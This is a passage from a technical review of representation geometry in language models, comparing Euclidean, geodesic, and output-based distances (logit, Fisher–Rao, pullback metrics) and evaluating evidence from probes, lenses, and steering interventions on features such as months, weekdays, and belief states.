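| PersonaManifold | yes, locally | yes | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The full method gains 5 to 6 percentage points over Euclidean distance. The gain is about as large (4.8 to 5.1 points) on multiple-choice answers alone, so it doesn't come from using one embedding distance to validate another. Although the triplets contrast very similar behaviour with very different behaviour, even the best distance gets almost a third of them wrong.

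The share of the gain that comes from curvature is less clear. Xu and colleagues attribute 2 to 2.5 points to rescaling, another 1 to 1.5 to following the graph, and the rest to the combination. But their second step goes from Mahalanobis to Isomap, which adds the graph but also removes rescaling. Compared with Euclidean distance, the graph alone adds about 3.6 points and rescaling alone about 2.3.

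A separate test in the same paper suggests that following the graph matters less. Without local rescaling, the paper's own method scores 63.8%, 63.1% and 62.0%, only 1.2 to 1.7 points above Euclidean distance. This version should be close to Isomap but scores about 2 points lower. Following the graph accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the improvement, depending on which comparison one trusts.

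A gain from using the graph does not necessarily mean the surface is curved either. If personas filled a flat ring, the shortest path between opposite sides would go around the hole, making it longer than the straight line between them even though the ring has no intrinsic curvature.

Xu and colleagues also sorted pairs by the ratio of geodesic to Euclidean distance. The improvement was 11 to 12 points in the quarter with the highest ratio and only 1 to 1.5 in the lowest quarter, where the surface is nearly flat by this measure. Some such pattern is inevitable, since two distances that nearly agree can't perform very differently. And because the geodesic distance includes the rescaling, a high ratio can reflect unequal directions as well as bending. Still, the choice between Euclidean and geodesic distance hardly matters for many pairs of personas and matters a lot for some.

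### Circles from word statistics

All these measurements assume that the curve represents an underlying quantity, such as the time of year. The model may instead have a separate yes-or-no feature for each month, and these features may form a circle because some months appear together more often than others.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage from Wikipedia. The network had far fewer dimensions than words, so the words' directions had to overlap (superposition). Overlap is usually harmful because each word partly activates the others. But if two words often occur together, the overlap helps, since the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas".

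January occurs more often with February and December than with August. The network therefore gave neighbouring months similar directions, and the twelve directions formed a circle. A linear readout recovered the presence of each month with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network's only task was to reconstruct which words had occurred, which did not require using the order of the months.

In this account, the same correlations between features can produce very different distances, depending on how tightly the network has to compress the features. In a simpler experiment with 12 cyclically correlated features, the features formed a circle in fewer than six dimensions. In six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and in twelve they were all perpendicular, so every pair was equally far apart. In the text experiment, the months' circle also faded as the network grew, sooner than the ordered structure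 of Roman numerals did.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape mathematically for word embeddings such as word2vec. These embeddings approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of normalised co-occurrence rates. If two months' normalised co-occurrence rate depends only on the time between them, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines around the year. The first pair gives a circle, and the higher frequencies add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they give a rippled open curve. The predictions also match the leading components of representations in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from circles and lattices to other kinds of symmetry.

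The derivation has an awkward consequence for geodesic distance. Karkada and colleagues find that, for months and years, the normalised co-occurrence falls off roughly as $e^{-d/\sigma}$, where $d$ is the time between two dates and $\sigma$ sets how fast the rate falls. An embedding with enough dimensions has dot products that follow the same formula, so for vectors of length one the squared chord is

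$$2 - 2e^{-d/\sigma} \approx \frac{2d}{\sigma}$$

for short gaps. The chord itself is then proportional to $\sqrt d$. Cutting a gap into $n$ steps gives a total length of $n\sqrt{2d/(n\sigma)} = \sqrt{2dn/\sigma}$, which grows without limit as the steps get finer. The second hypothesis of Modell and colleagues fails, because $g$ would need an infinite slope at zero. For short gaps, the quantity that matches time is the squared chord, as with distances in a syntax tree.

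A real network has finitely many dimensions, which removes the fastest oscillations and makes the path length finite. But the length then depends on how many components one keeps, which may be one reason Modell and colleagues needed a low-dimensional projection before their distances made sense.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Packing a continuous quantity into few dimensions produces the same ripples as compressing correlated words, so the shape alone can't distinguish the two. Prieto and colleagues separate features that record whether something is present from features that record a value, such as an angle or a coordinate. Their experiments suggest several tests.

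One check is whether the items occur together in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it wasn't trained on, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Correlations can't explain this result, so the network must have learned the coordinates because the task required them.

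This test needs care with real text because correlations can be indirect. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months and retrained their word embeddings. The months still formed a circle when the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. Many other words also vary with the season, and these are enough to put the months in order.

A second test is to remove directions and see whether the model can still do the task. In the city network, Prieto and colleagues kept only the coordinate directions and replaced the rest, over 90% of the dimensions, with their averages. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinate directions instead, it fell to 22%.

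The character count does well on tests of this kind. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of Claude's representation with the average for another count, the model's line-break prediction changed. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer trained to break lines, removing the counting subspace does no harm early in training but increasingly hurts performance as the curve forms. Co-occurrence is also a less natural explanation for character counts than for months, because a passage can mention several months but a position in a line has only one character count.

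The evidence for months is weaker. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is four months after June. Training the model to do better on these questions sharpened its circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, which it also uses for ordinary addition. Circles with other periods, including the twelve-month one, hardly changed. So although the model has a circle of months, it seems to number the months and add in base ten. Distance around the calendar may therefore play little part in month arithmetic, even though it looks well suited to that task.

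## Do the model's outputs define a distance of their own?

Chord and geodesic lengths both depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors. An output metric avoids this by comparing the model's predictions, so two representations are close if they lead to similar next-token probabilities. This distance is the same in every model with the same outputs. But there are several output metrics, and two steps of equal length under one can differ fourteenfold in length under another. Output metrics also can't detect differences between representations that don't affect the next token.

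### Three ways to compare outputs

The logit distance that Nielsen and colleagues use to compare two models can also compare two final-layer representations $h$ and $h'$ in one model. It is the length of the difference between their centred logit vectors. With $N$ tokens and an average unembedding of $u_{\text{avg}}$, this gives

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \sum_y \big[(h-h')\cdot(u_y - u_{\text{avg}})\big]^2 = (h-h')^\top N\Gamma\,(h-h'),$$

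where $\Gamma$ is, as before, the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. The matrix is the same everywhere in the space, and improbable tokens count as much as likely ones.

Improbable tokens contribute little to KL divergence. It isn't a metric, because the divergence from $P$ to $Q$ usually differs from the divergence from $Q$ to $P$, and it can violate the triangle inequality.

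The Fisher metric turns KL divergence into a proper distance by applying it only to very small steps. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gives the derivation. Let

$$\bar u(h) = \sum_y P(y \mid h)\,u_y$$

be the expected unembedding, the average of the unembeddings weighted by the model's current output probabilities. The gradient of $\log P(y \mid h)$ is $u_y - \bar u(h)$, so a small step $\delta$ changes the log probability of token $y$ by about $\delta\cdot(u_y - \bar u(h))$. These changes average zero under the current distribution. Their average square is $\delta^\top G(h)\,\delta$, with

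$$G(h) = \sum_y P(y \mid h)\,(u_y - \bar u(h))(u_y - \bar u(h))^\top ,$$

and the KL divergence caused by the step is about half of this. The matrix $G(h)$ is again a covariance matrix of the unembeddings, but weighted by the current output probabilities, so it changes from one representation to the next. To get the distance between two distant points, one adds up the lengths $\sqrt{\delta^\top G\,\delta}$ of small steps along a path and takes the shortest path.

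If the path may pass through any probability distribution, there is a formula for the result, which *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) lists among others:

$$d_{\text{FR}}(p,q) = 2\arccos\Big(\sum_y \sqrt{p_y\,q_y}\Big).$$

However, a model with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't produce every distribution, so the path may be longer if it has to stay among the distributions that the final layer can produce. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) points out that the length of the straight line between two representations is only an upper bound on the Fisher–Rao distance between their outputs.

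All three comparisons depend on $h$ only through the logits, and the matrix $A$ that relates equivalent models does not change the logits. In the earlier worked example, the nearest neighbour of $a$ by Euclidean distance was $b$ in one model and $c$ in the other. By all three comparisons, $b$ is closer in both models, because the logits at $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0, 1 and 2 in each, with the reference token at 0. The Fisher distance from $a$, for example, is 0.48 to $b$ and 0.87 to $c$ in both models.

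The same example shows a drawback of this agreement, which is that output metrics can fail to separate different representations. In the first model, the representation $(2,0)$ has the same logit as $c$ at $(0,2)$, so every output metric puts them at distance zero, although the Euclidean distance between them is 2.83. This can happen because two tokens are too few to meet the diversity condition in a two-dimensional space. When a model meets that condition, different final-layer vectors always have different outputs, so their output distance can't be zero.

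### Two tokens, two equal steps

Suppose a model has only two tokens, and let $z$ be the logit of one minus the logit of the other. The table compares a step from $z=0$ to $z=2$ with a step from $z=6$ to $z=8$.

| Step | Probability of the favoured token | Logit distance | KL divergence from start to end | Fisher distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 50% to 88% | 1.41 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 6 to 8 | 99.75% to 99.97% | 1.41 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

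The two steps are equally long by logit distance, but the first is about fourteen times as long by Fisher distance. With one variable, the Fisher matrix is $p(1-p)$, the variance of a biased coin flip, which is 0.25 at $z=0$ and about 0.0025 at $z=6$. The Fisher length of a small step in $z$ is proportional to the square root of this variance. The Fisher distance from $z=8$ to any larger value is less than 0.04.

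Both answers are valid. Fisher distance measures how easily someone could tell the two states apart by sampling tokens, and distinguishing probabilities of 99.75% and 99.97% would take thousands of samples. Logit distance measures evidence, and the two steps are equal by that measure because each multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

Chentsov's theorem, which Picozzi (2026) relies on in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, is a serious argument for the Fisher metric. It states that, up to a choice of unit, the Fisher metric is the only metric built from small steps that stays the same under transformations that preserve statistical information. For example, suppose we replace one of the two tokens with two variants and choose between them with a fair coin. The choice carries no information about the text, so the Fisher distances don't change.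 But the logit distance of each step in the table rises from 1.41 to 1.63, so it depends partly on how language is divided into tokens.

The theorem is a conclusive reason to use the Fisher metric only for someone who values this invariance more than anything the metric gives up. The closed-form distance can't exceed $\pi$, and it comes close to $\pi$ whenever two inputs have almost no likely continuations in common. A confident prediction of "cat" is then about as far from a confident prediction of "dog" as from one of "carburettor". Logit distance can differ between these two pairs because it depends on the unembeddings of all the tokens.

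The Fisher metric also depends on the sampling temperature, a user-chosen number that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 2, the Fisher distances in the table become 0.48 and 0.17, and their ratio falls from fourteen to less than three. Logit distances all halve, so their ratio stays the same. Using the outputs removes the arbitrary choice of coordinates, but the choice of output metric is a further assumption that can change which pairs count as close.

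### Two kinds of straight line

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study what softmax does to the geometry of the final layer. They start from the logarithm of the softmax denominator,

$$F(h) = \log \sum_y \exp(h\cdot u_y),$$

which is a convex function of $h$. Since $\log P(y \mid h) = h\cdot u_y - F(h)$, averaging the difference between the log probabilities at $h$ and $h'$ gives

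$$\text{KL}(P_h \,\|\, P_{h'}) = F(h') - F(h) - \bar u(h)\cdot(h'-h).$$

The gradient of $F$ at $h$ is $\bar u(h)$, so the right-hand side is the height of $F$ at $h'$ above its tangent plane at $h$. This height is called a Bregman divergence. If $F$ were $\tfrac12\|h\|^2$, it would be $\tfrac12\|h'-h\|^2$, half the squared Euclidean distance. For softmax, $F$ is a different convex function, so the geometry is different.

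Park and colleagues call $\bar u(h)$ the dual coordinate of $h$. Under the diversity condition, $h$ and $\bar u(h)$ determine each other, so both describe the same output distribution. In the two-token case with unembeddings 1 and 0, the representation is the logit $z$ and the dual coordinate is the probability $p$. A change of coordinates multiplies $h$ by $A$ and $\bar u(h)$ by $A^{-\top}$, so the dual coordinate transforms as probe weights do. This matters for steering, which the next section discusses.

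With two sets of coordinates, there are two ways to draw a straight line between two representations. The primal line averages the vectors themselves:

$$h_t = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 .$$

A straight line between two representations averages their logits, so each token's probability along it is a weighted geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. A token needs a reasonable probability at both ends to be likely in the middle. The dual line averages the expected unembeddings instead, so tokens that are likely at either end tend to stay likely.

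A made-up model with three tokens and two dimensions shows how different the midpoints can be.

| | "Paris" | "Berlin" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end | 90% | 0.01% | 9.99% |
| Other end | 0.01% | 90% | 9.99% |
| Midpoint of the primal line | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| Midpoint of the dual line | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. A language model favoured words such as "the" and "called" halfway along the primal line between a context that calls for "Paris" and one that calls for "Berlin". They also tested CLIP, which matches captions to photographs, on the lines between "a black dog" and "a white dog". CLIP favoured a photograph of a black-and-white dog halfway along the primal line, but still favoured photographs of black dogs and of white dogs halfway along the dual line.

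Their proof explains the difference. A point on the primal line minimises a weighted sum of the KL divergences from itself to the two ends, which heavily penalises giving probability to a token that is unlikely at either end. A point on the dual line minimises a weighted sum of the divergences from the two ends to itself, which heavily penalises giving too little probability to a token that is likely at either end.

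Their statement that the dual line corresponds to a linear mixture of the two distributions holds exactly in the table, but a model with many more tokens than dimensions usually can't produce the mixture. The dual line instead gives the distribution that the model can produce with the same expected unembedding as the mixture, and the two distributions can be quite different. Suppose a one-dimensional model has tokens with unembeddings −1, 0 and 1. At $h=-10$ it gives almost all the probability to one outer token, and at $h=10$ to the other. An equal mixture would give each outer token about half the probability. At the dual midpoint the expected unembedding is 0, so $h$ is also 0 and each of the three tokens has a probability of one third.

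### "Dually flat" does not mean Euclidean

Researchers call this geometry dually flat, which means only that each of the two coordinate systems has its own straight lines. Park and colleagues say in a footnote that these lines are not shortest paths under a metric. The term therefore doesn't justify using ordinary straight-line distance.

In the two-token model, three definitions of "halfway" give different results. Between $z=0$ and $z=8$, the primal midpoint, which averages the logits, gives the favoured token a probability of 98%. The dual midpoint, which averages the probabilities, gives 75%, and the point halfway by Fisher distance gives 85%.

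With three or more tokens, the Fisher metric also has intrinsic curvature. If one replaces each probability $p_y$ with $2\sqrt{p_y}$, the squares of the new coordinates add up to 4, so every distribution lies on a sphere of radius 2. Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the arc between two points on it. No flat map of a sphere preserves all distances, so no change of coordinates can make this metric Euclidean. (The distributions that a particular model can produce form a smaller surface inside the sphere, whose curvature may differ.)

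Curvature affects some lines more than others. According to *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026), the straight mixture of two distributions is at most $\pi/(2\sqrt2)$, or about 1.11, times as long as the shortest path. A primal line can exceed the shortest path by much more. In a more extreme version of the Paris and Berlin example, the primal line is about twice as long as the shortest path because it goes from being near-certain of "Paris" to near-certain of "the" before reaching near-certainty about "Berlin".

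In some regions, Fisher distance also stays small when the representation moves far. Park and colleagues note that when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, such as "father" and "uncle", the covariance matrix captures variation among only those tokens. The representation can then move some way in most other directions without changing the output much. They report that this happens often in practice.

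Logit distance has neither problem. Its matrix is constant, so one linear change of coordinates turns it into Euclidean distance, and its shortest paths are the primal lines. It is therefore a flat output metric, but it also counts logit differences for tokens that the model would never choose.

### A general theorem about pulled-back distances

The agreement between equivalent models is a special case of a more general result. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* for models that generate data from a hidden code. A variational autoencoder, for instance, draws a short vector $z$ as its code and passes it through a decoder network $f$ to produce an image. Two such models can generate exactly the same images from very different codes, and the map from one set of codes to the other need not be linear.

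Their solution, the pullback metric, measures the images rather than the codes. The length of a path between two codes is defined as the length of the path through image space that results from decoding every point on it. If $T = f_b^{-1}\circ f_a$ converts the codes of model $a$ into those of model $b$, then $f_b(T(z)) = f_a(z)$. A path and its converted version therefore decode to the same images in the same order, so they have the same length. Shortest paths, angles and volumes also agree as a result.

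Syrota and colleagues also prove that Euclidean distances between codes are identifiable only if the decoder's outputs form a surface with zero intrinsic curvature, such as a flat or rolled sheet, but not a sphere. Zero curvature isn't enough to make these distances identifiable, however. Logits are a linear function of the final representation, so they form a flat surface, but an invertible linear map can still change the Euclidean distances between representations. The flat distance that the outputs determine is the distance between logits.

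The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The codes occupy a closed and bounded region.
- Different codes have different outputs.
- Every small change to a code produces a change in the output to first order.
- The decoders being compared can produce the same set of outputs.

It also requires at least as many output dimensions as code dimensions, and a choice of metric on the outputs. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units of measurement, which makes the choice easier. Tokens have no such units, so the choice between logit and Fisher distance remains open.

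For language models, the final layer corresponds to the code and softmax to the decoder. The vector that the unembeddings multiply meets the theorem's assumptions if the diversity condition holds and the region is bounded. The vector before RMSNorm doesn't meet them, because changing its length doesn't change the output. But the theorem adds little here, since equal dot products already guarantee equal output metrics.

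A distance defined by the model's outputs would be more useful at earlier layers, where equivalent models can differ nonlinearly, but the assumptions are much harder to justify there. Later layers could map different vectors to the same output. Two networks can also give the same outputs for every text but different outputs for a vector that no text produces. A path between two representations passes through many such vectors, so its length in an earlier layer might differ between the networks, even though the distance between the two final output distributions would be the same.

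### Do output distances agree across trained models?

Syrota and colleagues tested whether pulled-back distances stay similar when a model is retrained. They trained 30 models from different random starts, picked 100 pairs of test images and measured how much each pair's distance varied across the models, relative to its average. One experiment used three classes of handwritten digits and a decoder that satisfies the assumptions. The other used photographs of celebrities and an ordinary decoder, which may map two codes to the same image. In both experiments, geodesic distances varied less than Euclidean ones.

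Their significance test takes as its null hypothesis that geodesic distances vary less, and they wrongly treat a *p*-value of 1.00 as strong evidence for it. The conclusion still holds, because *t*-statistics of −8.6 and −22.3 would decisively reject the opposite hypothesis. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from identifiability. The geodesic distances use an ensemble of eight decoders, while the Euclidean distances use no decoder, so averaging may account for some of the stability.

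Picozzi made a similar comparison for ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that aren't transformers. For each model, he calculated the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of texts in a common set, then checked how closely the models agreed on the ranking of the pairs. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations and 0.61 for distances between last-layer activations. For models with different vocabularies, he repeated the test with the probability of the next byte of text instead of the next token, and the agreement was 0.91.

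This is weaker evidence about internal geometry than the gap suggests. All ten models learned to predict human language, so their predictions and the distances between those predictions should be similar. Picozzi makes the same point and proves a bound on how far two accurate models can differ. Even so, the ten models' predictions for individual texts often differed substantially, so the agreement on ordering isn't trivial. The activation result is in one way more surprising, because equal outputs don't require Euclidean distances between activations to agree at all.

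### What the next token leaves out

The next word might be "said" after both "My sister, who is a doctor," and "My brother, who is a doctor,", with nearly the same probabilities, but a later pronoun will differ. A metric based on the next token puts the two texts almost at the same point, although the model has to distinguish them to predict the pronoun.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. A hidden Markov model produced each sequence by moving at random between a few hidden states and emitting a token at each move. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens can calculate a probability for each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state. It contains all the information in past tokens that helps predict future ones, so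 two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens.

The Random–Random–XOR process generates bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Suppose the observer knows where a group begins and has seen its first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so every next-token metric gives a distance of zero between having seen a 0 and having seen a 1. But after 0 the next two bits must be 00 or 11, and after 1 they must be 01 or 10. The Fisher–Rao distance calculated from the next two bits is therefore $\pi$, its maximum.

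Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's activations for every possible input and used linear regression to map them to the 36 belief states of this process. Pairwise distances in the transformer's belief-state representation matched distances between the true belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. For another process, in which belief states with different futures also have different next-token predictions, both matches were close.

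The 0.95 doesn't show that the raw activations have these distances, because the regression learned to reproduce the belief states and, like a distance probe, could stretch some directions and discard others. The regression also needed the activations of all the layers joined together, and the final layer represented the belief states poorly. The experiment does show that the transformer retained differences that its next-token outputs lacked. In a control with the other process, shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the regression fail.

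The linear form of this information also comes from training, and the task does not require it. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the Random–Random–XOR task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. Their experiments used processes with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, so models of real language may need a much more compressed code.

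An output metric could cover longer continuations, but the computation required grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations. The metric would also have to cover all the earlier layers at a position, not just the final representation, because later positions draw on those layers through attention.

### Measuring outputs from earlier layers

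To define a next-token metric at an earlier layer, one has to pass each change through the rest of the network. If $h_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$ and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the final representation with respect to $h_\ell$, then a small step $\delta$ becomes about $J\delta$ at the final layer. Its squared Fisher length is

$$\delta^\top J^\top G\,J\,\delta .$$

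If another network stores the layer in different coordinates and its later layers undo the change, $J$ changes to match and the length stays the same. This holds even for smooth nonlinear changes of coordinates.

Picozzi tested the formula by making small changes at three depths in 11 models and comparing the predicted KL divergence with the measured one. The ratio between them had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. This confirms the formula for small steps, but measuring a longer distance requires computing a new Jacobian at each point along a path. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that two activations can be close by Euclidean distance and far apart by this metric, or the reverse. However, they use the metric only as motivation, and their experiments use Euclidean distances to measure curvature.

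Many researchers instead read earlier layers with a "lens", which replaces the rest of the network with something simpler. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe two versions. Because each block adds its result to the residual stream, the final vector is $h_\ell$ plus the sum of all later updates. The logit lens sets those updates to zero and applies the final normalisation and unembeddings directly to $h_\ell$. The tuned lens first applies a trained map,

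$$h_\ell \;\mapsto\; T_\ell\,h_\ell + c_\ell ,$$

with one matrix $T_\ell$ and one vector $c_\ell$ per layer. Training chooses them to minimise the KL divergence between the model's actual output and the lens's output.

Both lenses imply a distance at layer $\ell$, but neither distance is the actual network's metric. The logit lens's distance would be correct if the later layers did nothing, so that $J$ was the identity matrix, and the tuned lens's would be correct if those layers applied the same linear map to every text.

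The logit lens can be badly wrong even about the model's predictions. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically gave some words too much probability and others too little, and the KL divergence between its average output and the model's was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted text better.

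Matching predictions on ordinary text doesn't guarantee the right distances, though. A metric depends on how the output would change if the representation moved, while the tuned lens can use any direction that happens to correlate with the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts evidence of this problem: when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and give the final answer. But Belrose and colleagues found that the directions with the most influence on the lens tended to influence the model too, so the correlations aren't all spurious.

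A newer method, the Jacobian lens, replaces $T_\ell$ with an average of the Jacobian over about a thousand prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the average covers effects on both current and later positions, so it can capture some differences that a next-token metric misses. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's readings were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. But an average Jacobian can't replace the metric. If moving along a direction makes a token more likely in half of all texts and less likely in the other half, the two effects can cancel in the average. They would not cancel in the Fisher length, which squares the effect in each text.

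## Do interventions show which distances the model uses?

Output metrics compare predictions, so they don't depend on coordinates, but they reveal little about how later layers use a representation. Interventions test this more directly, because researchers shift or overwrite a representation, run the rest of the network and see how the output changes. Two studies from 2026 found that moving a representation along a curved path disturbs the output less than moving it along a straight one. Neither shows that the model computes with a curved metric, because a readout based on Euclidean distance can produce the same pattern.

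### What an intervention adds to a probe

In the earlier helix example, the first coordinate is the number being represented, and 3 is at $(3, 5, 0)$. If we change this representation to $(3, -5, 0)$, a probe with weights $(1,0,0)$ still outputs 3. If the model's answer changes, later layers respond to a difference that doesn't affect the probe's output.

Interventions can also test points that no input produces. If representations lie on a flat, evenly spaced sheet, the midpoint between two of them represents the value halfway between, so overwriting a representation with that midpoint should give the output for that value. If they lie on a curved surface, the midpoint is usually off the surface, and the output may be quite different. This test can help distinguish the two geometries, which Kutluozen and colleagues showed an accurate probe cannot do.

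Changes of coordinates remain invisible, however. Let $R$ be the function that the later layers compute, and suppose a second network stores $Ah$ instead of $h$ and undoes the change afterwards, so that $R'(h') = R(A^{-1}h')$. Then

$$R'(Ah + Av) = R(h + v).$$

Every intervention on the first network has a counterpart on the second with exactly the same effect, but the lengths $\|v\|$ and $\|Av\|$ can differ. Straight lines in the first network's space also remain straight in the second's. Comparing straight and curved paths therefore can't single out Euclidean distance, because straight lines are the shortest paths under every metric that is the same throughout the space.

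Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network. But they argue that if rewriting the network can change a quantity without changing the outputs, researchers have to show that the quantity recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. The reported strength of a steering vector has a similar problem, because the same coefficient can mean steps of different lengths. One common method rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours but not across layers, and another doesn't rescale them at all.

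### Three cautions about steering evidence

Different steps in representation space can have nearly the same effect on a model's output. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) start from the Jacobian $J$ between a layer and the logits. If $Jn = 0$, then $J(v+n) = Jv$, so adding $n$ to a steering vector $v$ doesn't change the logits to first order. They built steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one changed trait scores by only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average.

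These results are weaker than the theory. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction rarely aligns with the few that affect formality, so its small effect doesn't show that $J$ maps it to zero. In the most striking case, two vectors for sentiment had a cosine of −0.54 but effects that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, which could also happen if neither vector changed the sentiment much. Still, equal effects on a trait don't guarantee equal displacements.

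A straight path can also give odd outputs because it leads to vectors that the later layers did not receive in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three popular intervention methods, including shifts along a mean difference. All three moved representations away from their natural distribution, even when the model's behaviour changed as intended.

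A final caution is that a geometry chosen with complete freedom may fit well even in a network that has learned nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied attempts to match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. If the map between them can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect match always exists under reasonable assumptions. With nonlinear maps, interventions had the predicted effect over 80% of the time even in randomly initialised models.

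### Steering along a manifold

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, a May 2026 study by Daniel Wurgaft, Can Rager and co-workers, compares the geometry of representations with that of outputs. In the main experiments, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, at layer 28 of 32.

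They reduced the representations to at most 64 principal components. For each answer, such as Wednesday, they averaged the representations of all prompts with that answer. They then drew a smooth curve, called the activation manifold, exactly through these averages. The curve is a cubic spline, and it closes into a loop for weekdays and months.

The behaviour manifold is a similar curve through the average output distributions. Each distribution lists the probabilities of the possible answers and of "anything else". The researchers took the square root of every probability and measured Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the resulting points, divided by $\sqrt2$.

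If the two manifolds have the same geometry apart from the choice of unit, path lengths along one should be proportional to path lengths along the other. To test this, the researchers measured the path between many pairs of points on each curve by adding up small steps, then correlated the two sets of lengths. They excluded pairs in which both points lay on the same stretch of curve between two averages, because these would have inflated the correlation.

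They then intervened in both directions. In the forward direction, they moved a representation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, along either the activation manifold or a straight line. At each step, they ran the later layers to get an output $p$ and measured its distance to the nearest distribution $q$ on the behaviour manifold as $-\log\sum_y\sqrt{p_y q_y}$. They then summed the 50 distances.

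In the reverse direction, they chose 20 distributions along the behaviour manifold and searched for a path of representations that would produce them. They started the search from a straight line and judged the fit only by the outputs. They then used $R^2$ to measure how closely the resulting path followed the activation manifold.

| Task | Correlation with path length on the behaviour manifold: activation manifold / straight line | Total deviation of outputs: activation manifold / straight line | $R^2$ with the activation manifold: recovered path / straight line |
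|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

On paths along the manifold, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more probable than any day. On average, the straight paths' outputs deviated 2.8 times as much as those of the manifold paths. The absolute difference varied a lot. The typical overlap $\sum_y\sqrt{p_yq_y}$ with the behaviour manifold was 0.90 on manifold paths and 0.76 on straight paths for ages, but 0.99 and 0.98 for weekdays.

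Similar results held for a two-dimensional feature that the model could learn only from its prompt. The researchers assigned ordinary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words. They then fitted a surface to the representations of the 25 positions. Path lengths on this surface had a correlation of 0.99 with path lengths on the behaviour manifold, while straight-line distances had a correlation of 0.90. Steering along one axis of the surface moved the output along one direction of the grid and hardly changed its position in the other direction.

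### How much of the match is built in?

The correlations make Euclidean distance look worse than it should because they compare straight-line distances in one space with lengths of curved paths in the other. Suppose both manifolds had the shape of the made-up circle of months described earlier. Straight-line distances on one would match those on the other perfectly, but would correlate at only 0.61 with path lengths on the other, not far from the 0.53 that Wurgaft and colleagues found for months. A fairer test would compare straight-line distances in both spaces.

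Path length on the behaviour manifold may also measure little more than the number of steps between answers. If a model gives 90% to the correct day and 5% to each neighbouring day, the Hellinger distance between two outputs is 0.76 for answers one day apart, 0.97 for two days and 1 for three. Distant answers are therefore all about equally far apart when compared directly. Measuring distance along the curve restores the order of the days, and if the model is equally confident about every day, symmetry makes the path length proportional to the number of days. A high correlation then requires only that the representations of successive days are also fairly evenly spaced.

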